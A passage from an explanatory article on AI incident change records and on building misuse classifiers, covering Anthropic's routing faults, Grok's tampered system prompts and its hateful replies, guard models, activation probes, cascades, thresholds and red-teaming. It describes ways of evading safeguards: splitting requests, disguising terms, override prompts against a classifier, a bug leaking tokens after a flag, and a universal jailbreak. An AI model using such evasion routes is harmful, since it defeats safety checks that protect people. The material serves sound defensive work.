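The postmortem gives both dates for the start of the compiler fault. Only the routing fault reached customers on other companies' clouds. On Bedrock, it peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. If the retailer had been using that model for its 9,000 daily calls, about 16 a day would have been misrouted at that rate, and its own CloudTrail would have had no entry to explain them.

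About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. This share is much higher than the share of requests affected because each person sends many requests. If chance alone had decided each request's route, someone who sent 100 requests at the initial 0.8% rate would have had a 55% chance (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰) of at least one going to the wrong server. But the routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-ups tended to go there too. Some users therefore got repeated poor answers while others noticed nothing, so their reports seemed to contradict each other.

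Anthropic evidently had records of its deployments, since it could later date them, but it lacked a clear way to connect complaints to particular changes. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the day of a routine change to *load balancing*, the system that spreads requests across servers. Engineers didn't immediately link the two. Checking the latest change straight away would have given them only part of the explanation, because that change had exposed more traffic to a fault that was already 24 days old.

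The compiler fault would have been even harder to find in a change log, because the change that exposed it would have looked like an improvement. In December 2024, Anthropic had added a workaround for a bug that sometimes dropped the most probable next token. The August code fixed what engineers believed was the cause, so they removed the workaround, which had also been hiding the deeper compiler fault.

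Engineers eventually matched changes to symptoms, though the strength of the evidence varied. Some users who wrote in English had received Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, which suggested a fault in how the system chose tokens. Anthropic confirmed the compiler fault on Haiku 3.5, but for Opus 3 it had only user reports consistent with the fault. It never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too, which was sensible because doing so had little downside.

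Anthropic's privacy controls slowed this work. They limit how and when engineers can open users' conversations, particularly ones that users haven't submitted as feedback, so engineers couldn't freely search for the bad answers they needed to reproduce the faults. Anthropic says detailed user reports helped isolate the faults. Better links between changes and quality measurements would have reduced the need to read conversations, but probably not removed it.

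Anthropic's public account also changed during the investigation. On 9 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the incident's status page, described two faults and said that the routing fault had ended on 4 September. The postmortem described three faults and said that deployment of the routing fix only began on 4 September. The rollout finished on 16 September on Anthropic's own platform and Google Cloud and, according to the postmortem, on 18 September on Bedrock. Anyone who used the status page to decide which conversations to recheck would have left out affected conversations from after 4 September.

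### The change to Grok's system prompt

In May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. According to xAI's statement, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May. xAI said that the change instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made it had bypassed the company's code review for prompts.

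As a public change record, xAI's statement is incomplete. It gives a time and a rough description of the change, but not who made it, how they got around the review, or the wording before and after. The time is also ambiguous. xAI gave it in "PST" (Pacific Standard Time), but California was on daylight time in May, so the change could have happened at 10:15 or 11:15 UTC. An hour's uncertainty can make it unclear whether a harmful reply came before or after a change, which is a good reason to keep logs in UTC.

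xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, to add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review, and to set up a round-the-clock team for bad answers that automated systems missed. The extra checks mattered most. Publication and monitoring can help people discover a bad prompt, but only after it is in use. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. In July, the Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) asked the company which checks it had actually put in place.

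By then Grok had failed again, this time by praising Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update to code that fed into the chatbot had brought back a set of old instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update was live for 16 hours. Someone reviewing only edits to the prompt file might well have missed it, because it was in other code.

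The public prompt history did not show it either. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison noticed that one of the lines xAI blamed, about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct, did not appear in the prompts xAI had published. xAI was updating the published prompts by hand, and Willison suggested updating them automatically with each deployment. Someone updating a record by hand may forget to publish a change, so the record may differ from what the model received. When an application assembles its instructions from several places, the company needs to record the final text as well as the files it came from.

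### From a change to its effect

A change log can show that a setting changed, but not how the change affected the model's behaviour. Even with the July instructions available, xAI's engineers had to run *ablations*, tests that remove part of a system to see what difference it makes. These led them to three lines, including one that told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. When the post was hateful, that line encouraged Grok to be hateful too, though the instruction itself looks harmless.

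Anthropic had a similar problem in 2026 with a change it had reviewed. According to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company added a line to Claude Code's system prompt on 16 April to limit the length of the model's messages, after several weeks of testing had found no loss of quality. When users complained, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. They reversed the change on 20 April.

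A drop of that size is easy to miss. Suppose the model completed 70% of tasks with the old prompt and 67% with the new one. A test that gave each prompt a separate set of tasks would need roughly 3,750 tasks per set to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Giving both prompts the same tasks would reduce that number, but a test with a few hundred tasks could still easily miss the drop.

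The change log can also be misleading if it records what engineers meant a change to do rather than what it did. On 26 March, Anthropic released an update that was supposed to clear Claude's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour away. Because of a bug, it kept clearing the reasoning at every turn after that, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The update had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

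Anthropic has since said that it will run a broad set of tests for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and will release changes gradually if they might make the model less capable. It also said it has built tools to make prompt changes easier to review and audit. A gradual release makes the change log much more useful, provided the company records which users have the new version. Staff can then compare users with and without the change on the same day, which helps to separate its effect from other events that week.

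## Building a misuse classifier

To build a misuse classifier, a company writes a policy, collects and labels examples, chooses a model, decides what text the model receives, sets a threshold and decides what happens when a score crosses it. The first two steps matter most, because a classifier trained on inconsistent labels will probably repeat the inconsistency at any threshold.

### A policy that two people apply alike

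A usable policy settles ambiguous cases in advance. Suppose the furniture retailer wants to catch people seeking other customers' addresses, and its policy says only "Flag suspicious requests for personal information." A customer then asks which address he gave for his sister's birthday armchair. One reviewer might flag the question because the address is his sister's, while another might let it through because he typed it in himself.

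OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends dividing a policy into four parts. (Gpt-oss-safeguard is a pair of freely downloadable models that classify text under whatever policy a developer supplies.) The retailer might fill in the parts like this:

| Part | The retailer's version |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Answer 1 if the exchange breaks this policy and 0 if it doesn't. |
| Definitions | "Another customer" means anyone except the holder of the account that is logged in. |
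| Criteria | Violation: trying to get another customer's address, phone number or order history. Safe: asking about one's own details, or about an address one entered for a gift. |
| Examples | "Which address did I give for my sister's armchair?" (0) "My neighbour bought this sofa too. What's her flat number?" (1) |

The guide suggests four to six short borderline examples, with some on each side of the line. It warns against words such as "generally" and "usually", and recommends stating which rule takes priority when two conflict. Some cases will remain unclear, such as a woman who says she is calling about her sick mother's order, and the guide recommends having a way to send these to a human reviewer.

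A misuse classifier's policy needs to define permitted content as carefully as restricted content. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe how Anthropic wrote its policy as a *constitution*, a set of plain-language rules listing permitted and restricted content. For chemical weapons, the rules permit explaining high-school chemistry but not scaling up production of restricted chemicals. They consider the permitted list essential for limiting refusals of harmless requests.

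A company can look for vague wording in its policy before asking anyone to label content. *CoPE* (2025) describes binocular labelling, in which a language model rewrites the policy in different words with the same meaning. Labelling the same content under both versions helps expose ambiguity. If a post breaks one version but not the other, the wording probably needs work. *CoPE* also warns that a model given a vague hate-speech policy can get most labels right by relying on general ideas of what is offensive instead of following the policy.

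The next test is whether labellers agree. The simplest measure is the share of items that two labellers mark the same way, but this can mislead when violations are rare. If two labellers each flagged a random 1% of the retailer's conversations, they would still agree on about 98% of all conversations. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for chance agreement by calculating (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). These two labellers would score about 0, where 1 is perfect agreement.

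*CompOrca* (2026), which labels whether answers in a training dataset comply with the request, shows that labelers can agree closely when the rules are specific. Two people used a written codebook that settled awkward cases. For example, picking "not enough information" counts as compliance when a multiple-choice question offers it as an option. They agreed on 96.7% of 150 examples. Chance agreement was about 50%, so kappa was 0.93.

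Agreement on labels is much lower for text near a policy boundary. In *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety test, ten people labeled each sampled item. Their individual labels matched a language model's 88.1% of the time for simple queries, but only 72.6% for responses written to fall close to the boundary. On text like this, a classifier that agrees with one person's labels 90% of the time may have learned that person's habits as well as the policy.

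### Examples of both kinds

The retailer could take harmless examples from its prompt log, but harmful ones are rarer, and a new company may have none. The retailer can write a few dozen harmful examples itself and use a language model to produce variations.

Sharma and colleagues did this on a large scale. A model trained to be helpful but not to refuse generated requests covering the constitution's categories, then both harmful and harmless answers. Another model removed accidental refusals. The researchers translated and paraphrased the examples, changed the system prompts and added known *jailbreaks* (phrasings meant to get past a model's safeguards). They also had a model invent new attacks. For ordinary harmless text, they used material from contractors instead of customers' conversations, which protected privacy but may have made the examples less like real traffic.

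The most useful harmless examples, called *hard negatives*, look like misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind collected them for a classifier that detects requests for help with cyberattacks. Security experts labelled harmless questions, such as how attackers carried out the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax. The researchers also generated conversations that seem to be building towards an attack but never become malicious. Without hard negatives, a classifier could do well in training by flagging every mention of hacking.

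A company should hold back some examples for testing, and these should differ from the training examples in more than wording. Google trained its classifier on ordinary traffic from one product and tested it on traffic from another. It also made sure no prompt appeared in more than one set. If the retailer had a model write 20 versions of one request and split them between training and testing, the test would mostly measure whether the classifier recognised that request.

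Language models can do much of the labelling, but a person has to check the items they label inconsistently. In *CompOrca*, a model labelled each item five times. When one or two of the five labels were "non-compliant", the majority label matched the human label less than half the time. Dropping every item with a split vote reduced the sample from 450 to 300 and raised agreement with human labels from 83% on a single pass to 92%. But the dropped items are likely to be borderline, so a company that drops them may train a classifier only on easy cases. Sending them to human labellers is slower but probably better.

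### Guard models

A *guard model* is a model trained to classify text for safety. Many guard models started as general language models. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), Meta built Llama Guard 3 from its Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). WildGuard, built from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, checks whether a request is malicious, whether the answer is unsafe and whether the answer is a refusal.

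Newer guard models can be much smaller. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 0.3 billion parameters that scores a text in one pass for 14 kinds of harm and 11 jailbreak strategies, whereas larger guards usually write out their verdict one token at a time. The developers report that on public tests its accuracy was competitive with that of guards 23 to 90 times larger, with up to 17 times less delay. They took these measurements themselves, so the retailer would need to check the model on its own conversations.

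The drawback of a fine-tuned classifier is that its policy is implicit in its training data. If the retailer decided to let customers ask which town a gift was going to, it would have to relabel the affected examples and train the classifier again. Some guard models let users change the policy without retraining. Llama Guard 4 comes with Meta's list of harms, but *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) explains how to replace that list when calling the model. However, a model trained on one list may not apply a different one well.

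### Models that read the policy at run time

Gpt-oss-safeguard receives the policy along with the text to classify, so the retailer could change the rule about gifts by editing a sentence. The model can return just a 0 or 1, name the rule that applies or add a short explanation. Developers can also choose how much it reasons before answering.

This flexibility has a cost in speed and sometimes in accuracy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform it. In OpenAI's internal test, the larger model labelled 46.3% of items correctly under every policy supplied, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode. The test is harsh, because one mistake makes the whole item wrong: a model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven independent policies would score only 48%. On an older set of moderation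 examples, the larger and smaller versions of gpt-oss-safeguard had the same F1 score, 82.9%. (F1 combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that the model flags.)

OpenAI's guide suggests keeping a policy to about 400–600 tokens, although the model can handle around 10,000. Adding more policies to the same prompt slightly reduces accuracy. Making a separate call for each policy is an alternative, but it multiplies the cost. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* applied one social network's policy with another guard model, Shieldstral, using ten calls per post, one for each kind of harm, and sending the full policy every time.

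A classifier that follows written instructions may also follow instructions hidden in the text it is checking. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the policy goes in the system message and the text to classify goes in the user message. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test with user messages meant to override the system message. The larger model resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%, both worse than the general models OpenAI built them from. OpenAI tested the models as chatbots, so the rates may differ in classification, but a company should test for the problem before relying on the verdicts. OpenAI also warns that the model's written reasoning can describe a policy other than the one it received, so a reviewer shouldn't treat that reasoning as proof of how the model reached its decision.

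Several projects have tried to make policy-reading models faster. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that reasons about only some of the policies it receives. It scored an F1 of 88.2 on policies supplied at run time, close to the 88.8 of a general model with 26 billion parameters. *LPG* (2026) replaces written reasoning with compressed internal steps. If these results hold up on live traffic, fixed-policy guards could lose much of their speed advantage.

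### Probes on the model's own activations

While a language model processes text, it calculates long lists of numbers for each token, called *activations*. A *linear probe* uses these numbers to estimate whether the text is harmful:

score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

The list of activations for one token is h, and w is a list of weights of the same length. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, b. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns the total, z, into a score between 0 and 1. For example, with only three activations, if h is (2, −1, 0.5), w is (1.5, 0.5, −2) and b is −1, the total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 − 1 = 0.5, which gives a score of 0.62. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts w and b until harmful examples score high and harmless ones score low.

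Probes need little computation because they reuse activations the model has already calculated to produce its answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes the successor to Anthropic's 2025 system, estimates that a probe using every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

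Scores can vary sharply from one token to the next, so during training Anthropic averages the totals over the last 16 tokens before applying the sigmoid. Suppose a harmless token has a total of 8 and the 15 tokens before it have totals of −4 each. That token would score 0.9997 on its own, but the average is (8 − 60)/16 = −3.25, which gives a score of only 0.04. If all 16 tokens had a total of 2, the score would be 0.88, so consistently high totals can raise the score more than a single spike. In live use, Anthropic instead uses a running average that mixes each new total with the previous average, because the system then has to store only one number.

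The probe scores every token, but each training label applies to a whole exchange. A harmful conversation and a harmless one may begin with the same greeting, and ordinary training would push that greeting's score towards a half because it appears with both labels. Anthropic instead gives most weight to the tokens where the probe most strongly predicts harm, so the greeting can keep a low score even when the rest of the conversation is harmful.

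Kramár and colleagues found that one of Google's linear probes, which averaged token scores over the whole prompt, missed 99% of attacks hidden in long prompts. If a 900,000-token prompt contains 60 harmful tokens that score 10 each, and all the others score −2, the average rises only from −2 to −1.9992. Using the highest running average instead reduced the miss rate to under 2%, but that probe also flagged nearly 14% of ordinary long coding requests, perhaps because such a long text is likely to have a high-scoring stretch somewhere.

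The researchers' preferred design calculates a weighted average over each window of ten tokens, using learned weights, and takes the highest average. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the ordinary long requests. Training another design directly on long prompts worked about as well overall but cost 22 times as much.

Only someone who runs the served model can use a probe. Bedrock sends the retailer Claude's text but not its activations, so the retailer can't build a probe for Claude. A provider also has to retrain its probe for each new model, because the probe's weights only work on activations from the model it was trained on.

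### Prompts, answers and whole exchanges

A classifier that receives only the prompt can stop a request before the model answers, but the prompt may not contain enough information to identify misuse. "What's the address on order 40817?" is harmless if the order belongs to the person asking. The answer alone isn't enough either, since it just contains an address. The retailer's classifier needs the question, the answer and the identity of the account holder.

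Anthropic's 2025 system used separate classifiers for inputs and outputs, both fine-tuned language models. After each token, the output classifier scored how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and the system stopped the answer if a score crossed the threshold. This let the system send the answer to the user while the model was still writing it. The input classifier was meant partly to catch requests written to make the output unreadable to the output classifier. The two classifiers together added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

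Sharma and colleagues also found a fault in the code connecting the classifiers to the model. For a time, red-teamers (people invited to attack the system) could receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. One red-teamer who appeared to have beaten the classifiers had in fact benefited from this fault. A company therefore has to test the whole system, including whether the output stops when the classifier flags it.

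Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes another weakness of the separate classifiers. An attacker could split a harmful request into parts that looked innocent, or ask the model to disguise dangerous terms in its answer. An answer about "food flavourings" looks harmless unless the classifier also has the prompt that gave the phrase another meaning.

The successor therefore uses an *exchange classifier*, which scores the answer together with the conversation that led to it. In Anthropic's tests this cut successful attacks by more than half, but running it on all traffic took 50% more compute than the two separate classifiers.

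### A cheap first stage

To reduce the compute needed, Anthropic used a *cascade*, in which a small classifier checks all the traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to one that uses more compute. In the version built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first stage is a linear probe on that model's activations. If the probe's score crosses a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the exchange.

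According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the system makes its final decision by adding 55% of the probe's pre-sigmoid output to 45% of the external classifier's. If the probe outputs 2 and the external classifier outputs −4, the result is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, which the sigmoid converts to a score of 0.33. Combining the two helps because their mistakes overlap less than those of two external classifiers.

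During a month of live traffic from December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. If the first stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange and the second uses 100, the average is 1 + 0.055 × 100 = 6.5 units per exchange, compared with 100 for sending everything to the second-stage classifier. If the first stage escalated 20% of traffic, the average would rise to 21. When the first stage uses this little compute, nearly all of the total depends on how much traffic it escalates.

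The paper gives the computing cost of four systems, relative to Anthropic's own version of the earlier design:

| System | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% |
| One exchange classifier for all traffic | 150% |
| Two external classifiers in a cascade | 27.8% |
| Probe first, then probe and external classifier together | 3.5% |

The final system therefore uses about one-fortieth of the compute of the single exchange classifier and an eighth of that of the earlier cascade. The paper also reports a hundredfold reduction, but that comes from a separate experiment on exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. This is consistent with the older figures, since 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%.

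Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because it only sends exchanges to a second classifier and doesn't refuse them. Most of the affected users will never know. A missed attack is more serious, since the second stage never receives it. If the first stage catches 95% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 90% of those it receives, the cascade catches at most 85.5%. Anthropic therefore sets the first threshold low and accepts the extra checks.

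Google's cascade uses two thresholds, so that the probe alone classifies exchanges it scores as clearly harmless or harmful, and a language model checks those in between. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues caution that the error bars for most settings overlap, so the saving is better established than the improvement in accuracy.

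In a third approach, OpenAI first uses small classifiers to select text on subjects such as biology and self-harm, whether or not it looks harmful. Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal counterpart to gpt-oss-safeguard, then checks the selected text against a detailed policy. OpenAI trained it by rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts. In some launches, OpenAI has used as much as 16% of its total computing for this kind of reasoning. Anthropic's 1% is for one system that checks text for one group of dangers, so the two figures don't show which method is more efficient.

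The four designs compare roughly as follows.

| Design | Cost per exchange | Delay | Changing the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fine-tuned classifier or guard model | Low to moderate, depending on size | Short | Usually needs new labels and retraining |
| Model that reads the policy | High, especially with long reasoning | Often the longest | Edit the text and test it again |
| Linear probe | Almost nothing for whoever runs the served model | Almost none | Needs new labels and quick retraining |
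| Cascade | Depends mainly on the share escalated | Short for most exchanges, longer for escalated ones | May require changes to every stage |

With 9,000 calls a day, the retailer would probably do best to start with a model that reads the policy, and to run it just after each conversation so that customers don't have to wait. Staff could correct the policy as they learned from the model's mistakes. Once they had checked thousands of examples, they could train a small classifier to block requests in real time.

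It is uncertain whether probes are also harder to fool. Anthropic says they are, because a model's activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its answer. In Google's tests on known jailbreaks, its preferred probe missed 2.4% of attacks and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.7%. But when another model rewrote the attacks as stories, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. Google's probe read only prompts and covered cyberattacks, while Anthropic's read whole exchanges and covered other weapons, so one company's result may not hold for the other's probe.

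### Setting the threshold

A lower threshold catches more misuse but also interrupts more harmless conversations, so the company has to decide how much each kind of mistake matters. Google gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false alarms on harmless security questions. It then chose the threshold with the lowest weighted average error on examples the classifier hadn't trained on.

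Suppose there is one test set of each kind. At a low threshold, the classifier flags 1% of ordinary traffic and 10% of harmless security questions, and misses 10% of attacks. The weighted error is (50 × 1 + 2 × 10 + 5 × 10)/57, or 2.1%. At a higher threshold, the three rates are 0.2%, 5% and 15%, and the weighted error falls to 1.7%. The higher threshold is better by Google's method, even though it misses 50% more attacks, because ordinary requests vastly outnumber attacks.

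Those weights might be wrong for a danger where one successful misuse could kill many people. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched Claude Fable 5 in June with almost all biology questions blocked, because it judged that the model could significantly help someone make a biological weapon. *Safety margin* is Anthropic's term for the range of probably harmless requests that it blocks as a precaution, and it set a larger margin for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

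Developers can also reduce false alarms by retraining the classifier instead of raising the threshold. In August, Anthropic rewrote its biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, biology questions triggered the safeguard about 85% less often. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests (those with both good and dangerous uses), but it didn't publish the share of these requests that the classifier misses. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from the classifier getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and how much came from it being more lenient.

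False alarms can also rise when a company responds to a new threat. Anthropic said in July that a new cybersecurity classifier for Fable 5 flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

### Choosing the action

A flag can lead to a refusal, a stopped answer or a note for later review. A provider with several models can also send the request to a less capable one. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 does this with certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and *distillation* (using one model's answers to train another). By August, flagged biology questions were going to Claude Opus 5. A student who triggers the biology classifier by mistake therefore still gets an answer. Because a false alarm does less harm this way, a wider safety margin is easier to justify.

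The user should normally know that this has happened. For some requests outside cybersecurity and biology, Anthropic first used safeguards that users couldn't see. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because attackers can probe them, and that hidden ones had let it release the model sooner with few false alarms. It called this "the wrong tradeoff" and said that flagged requests would now visibly switch to another model. Developers who call the model from their own software would also receive a reason, which they can log.

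The action can also depend on who is asking. Anthropic offers verified life-science professionals access to several of its models with more permissive biology safeguards. The retailer could do something similar on a smaller scale. Its delivery staff need customers' addresses, so the classifier could allow their requests while still flagging the same question from a shopper. This exception would be reliable only if the login reliably identifies staff.

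## Measuring false positives and missed misuse

A classifier's errors are *false positives* (harmless exchanges that it flags) and *false negatives* (harmful exchanges that it misses). Its correct results are *true positives* (harmful exchanges that it flags) and *true negatives* (harmless exchanges that it doesn't flag).

Take an imaginary provider that handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier flags 90% of the harmful exchanges and 0.38% of the harmless ones, which gives these daily results:

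| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 true positives | 10 false negatives | 100 |
| Harmless | About 38,000 false positives | About 9,961,900 true negatives | 9,999,900 |

*Recall* is the share of harmful exchanges that the classifier flags. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags, and *precision* is the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful.

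recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives) = 90 ÷ 100 = 90%

false-positive rate = false positives ÷ (false positives + true negatives) = 38,000 ÷ 9,999,900 = 0.38%

precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives) = 90 ÷ 38,090 = 0.24%

This classifier classifies about 99.6% of exchanges correctly, but more than 99% of its flags are wrong because harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to one. Overall accuracy is a useless measure here, since a program that never flagged anything would be right 99.999% of the time.

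### Why most flags can be wrong

If the provider cuts the false-positive rate to 0.05% and keeps the same recall, wrong flags fall to about 5,000 a day and precision rises to 1.8%. The general formula is:

precision = b × r ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate (0.001% in the example), r is recall and f is the false-positive rate. For half the flags to be right at this base rate, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 111,000 harmless exchanges.

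A second check on the flagged exchanges is usually a more realistic way to improve precision. For example, the check might pass 95% of the true positives and 2% of the false positives.

| First-stage false-positive rate | Wrong flags a day | Precision | Wrong flags after second check | Precision after second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 38,000 | 0.24% | 760 | 10% |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 1.8% | 100 | 46% |

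The second check also lowers recall, from 90% to 85.5%.

The last column is right only if the two stages make mistakes independently, which they seldom do. The 2% might come from a test on ordinary conversations, whereas the second check receives only conversations that the first stage has flagged. Both stages may wrongly flag a nurse's question about fatal doses, for example. If the second check kept 20% of the 5,000 wrong flags instead of 2%, 1,000 would remain and precision would be about 8%.

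Combining a probe with a separate classifier reduces this overlap, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al.) measured the effect on attempted attacks, so its results don't show how often the two stages wrongly flag the same harmless conversation.

Researchers have found low precision in related detectors too. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes one with an AUROC of 0.879. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful item higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If 2% of the agents' runs were attacks, a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks would produce 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If 0.1% of runs were attacks, only 0.4% of alerts would be correct.

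The base rate can also change which of two detectors is the better choice. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a single detector of AI-generated images with a combination of several. If 1% of images were AI-generated, the single detector's precision would be 57% and the combination's 13%, because the combination wrongly flags genuine images 9.4 times as often.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) therefore measures recall with the false-positive rate kept below 10%, rather than F1, which changes with the share of harmful items in the test. This is a fair way to compare research monitors, but at the imaginary provider's volume a 10% rate would mean a million wrong flags a day.

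### The flag rate on live traffic

A provider can count its flags straight away, but it can't count its false positives until someone has worked out which flags are wrong. The two rates are related as follows:

flag rate = b × r + (1 − b) × f

The flag rate is therefore a weighted average of recall and the false-positive rate. If the classifier flags a larger share of harmful exchanges than of harmless ones, the false-positive rate is lower than the flag rate. When correct flags are a tiny share of all flags, the two rates are almost equal. In the example with 5,000 wrong flags, the flag rate is 0.0509% and the false-positive rate is 0.05%.

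You can't tell from a low flag rate how many flags are right. Suppose another provider also flags 0.05% of 10 million exchanges, but 4,000 of its exchanges are harmful and it catches 90% of those. Then 3,600 of its 5,000 flags are right, so its precision is 72%, and its false-positive rate is only 0.014%.

The limit also applies only to the traffic and the unit the provider counted. A security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief said Anthropic had reported a false-positive rate of roughly 5% for Claude Fable 5. The figure probably comes from Anthropic's statement that Fable 5 switches to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions. That is a flag rate, and it counts sessions rather than exchanges. If each exchange independently had a 0.25% chance of being flagged, about 5% of 20-exchange sessions would contain at least one flag.

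### What Anthropic's 0.38% and 0.05% measure

The two rates in the example match figures that Anthropic published for its Constitutional Classifiers, but neither figure is strictly a false-positive rate.

To measure false positives, Sharma and colleagues took a random sample of 5,000 conversations from free and paying users of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. They compared how often Claude refused with and without classifiers for chemical weapons. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. When they announced the paper, they said this increase was not statistically significant. The method doesn't count harmless conversations that the classifiers flagged but Claude would have refused anyway, so the classifiers' false-positive rate could in principle be higher than 0.38%.

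The figure also applies only to a narrow set of rules. An earlier prototype, which covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well, refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. With better training methods, refusals under the same wider rules fell to about 1.74%.

The 0.05% comes from a *shadow deployment*, in which a company runs a classifier on live traffic and records its decisions without acting on them. Anthropic ran its newer system this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Shadow deployment lets a company test a classifier on real requests without exposing users to its mistakes. The company can also save the scores and calculate how many exchanges each possible threshold would have flagged.

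A shadow deployment, in which the classifier flags prompts but blocks nothing, doesn't show how people react to being blocked. Someone who receives a refusal may rephrase the question three times and add three more flags, and an attacker may try another disguise. The flag rate may therefore change once the classifier starts blocking.

Cunningham and colleagues define the 0.05% as the proportion of queries refused, but a classifier in shadow deployment doesn't refuse anything, so they presumably mean queries that the system would have refused. An appendix attributes the same rate to the first week after deployment, which leaves the period unclear. Anthropic called it a refusal rate "on harmless queries" in its summary, but the paper doesn't describe anyone separating harmless queries from harmful ones. The 0.05% is therefore an upper limit on the false-positive rate for that traffic, though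 the difference is small if misuse is as rare as Anthropic suggests.

Anthropic's summary also presents the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. The two systems guarded different models, followed different rules and handled different traffic. The paper has a closer comparison, with Anthropic's own newer version of the old design:

| System | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% |
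| One exchange classifier | 0.038% |
| Two external classifiers in a cascade | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and external classifier together | 0.050% |

In this comparison, the final system flags about a third less traffic than the old design but more than either of the two intermediate systems. Its main advantage is that it uses less compute. These four rates may reflect differences in traffic, since the systems were not all used on the same model.

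### What the red-teaming showed

Flags on live traffic provide little information about determined attackers, so Anthropic paid people to attack its classifiers. In the first programme, 183 active participants tried to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent about 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None found a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that worked on all ten questions. But they attacked the prototype that refused 44% of ordinary traffic, so their failure is weak evidence that the classifiers with the 0.38% figure would resist similar attacks.

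In February 2025, Anthropic opened a public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Sharma and colleagues, 339 people with some success at jailbreaking spent about 3,700 hours on it. The system held for five days, then four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants had an easier task than real attackers in some ways, because an automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic didn't repair weaknesses during the week.

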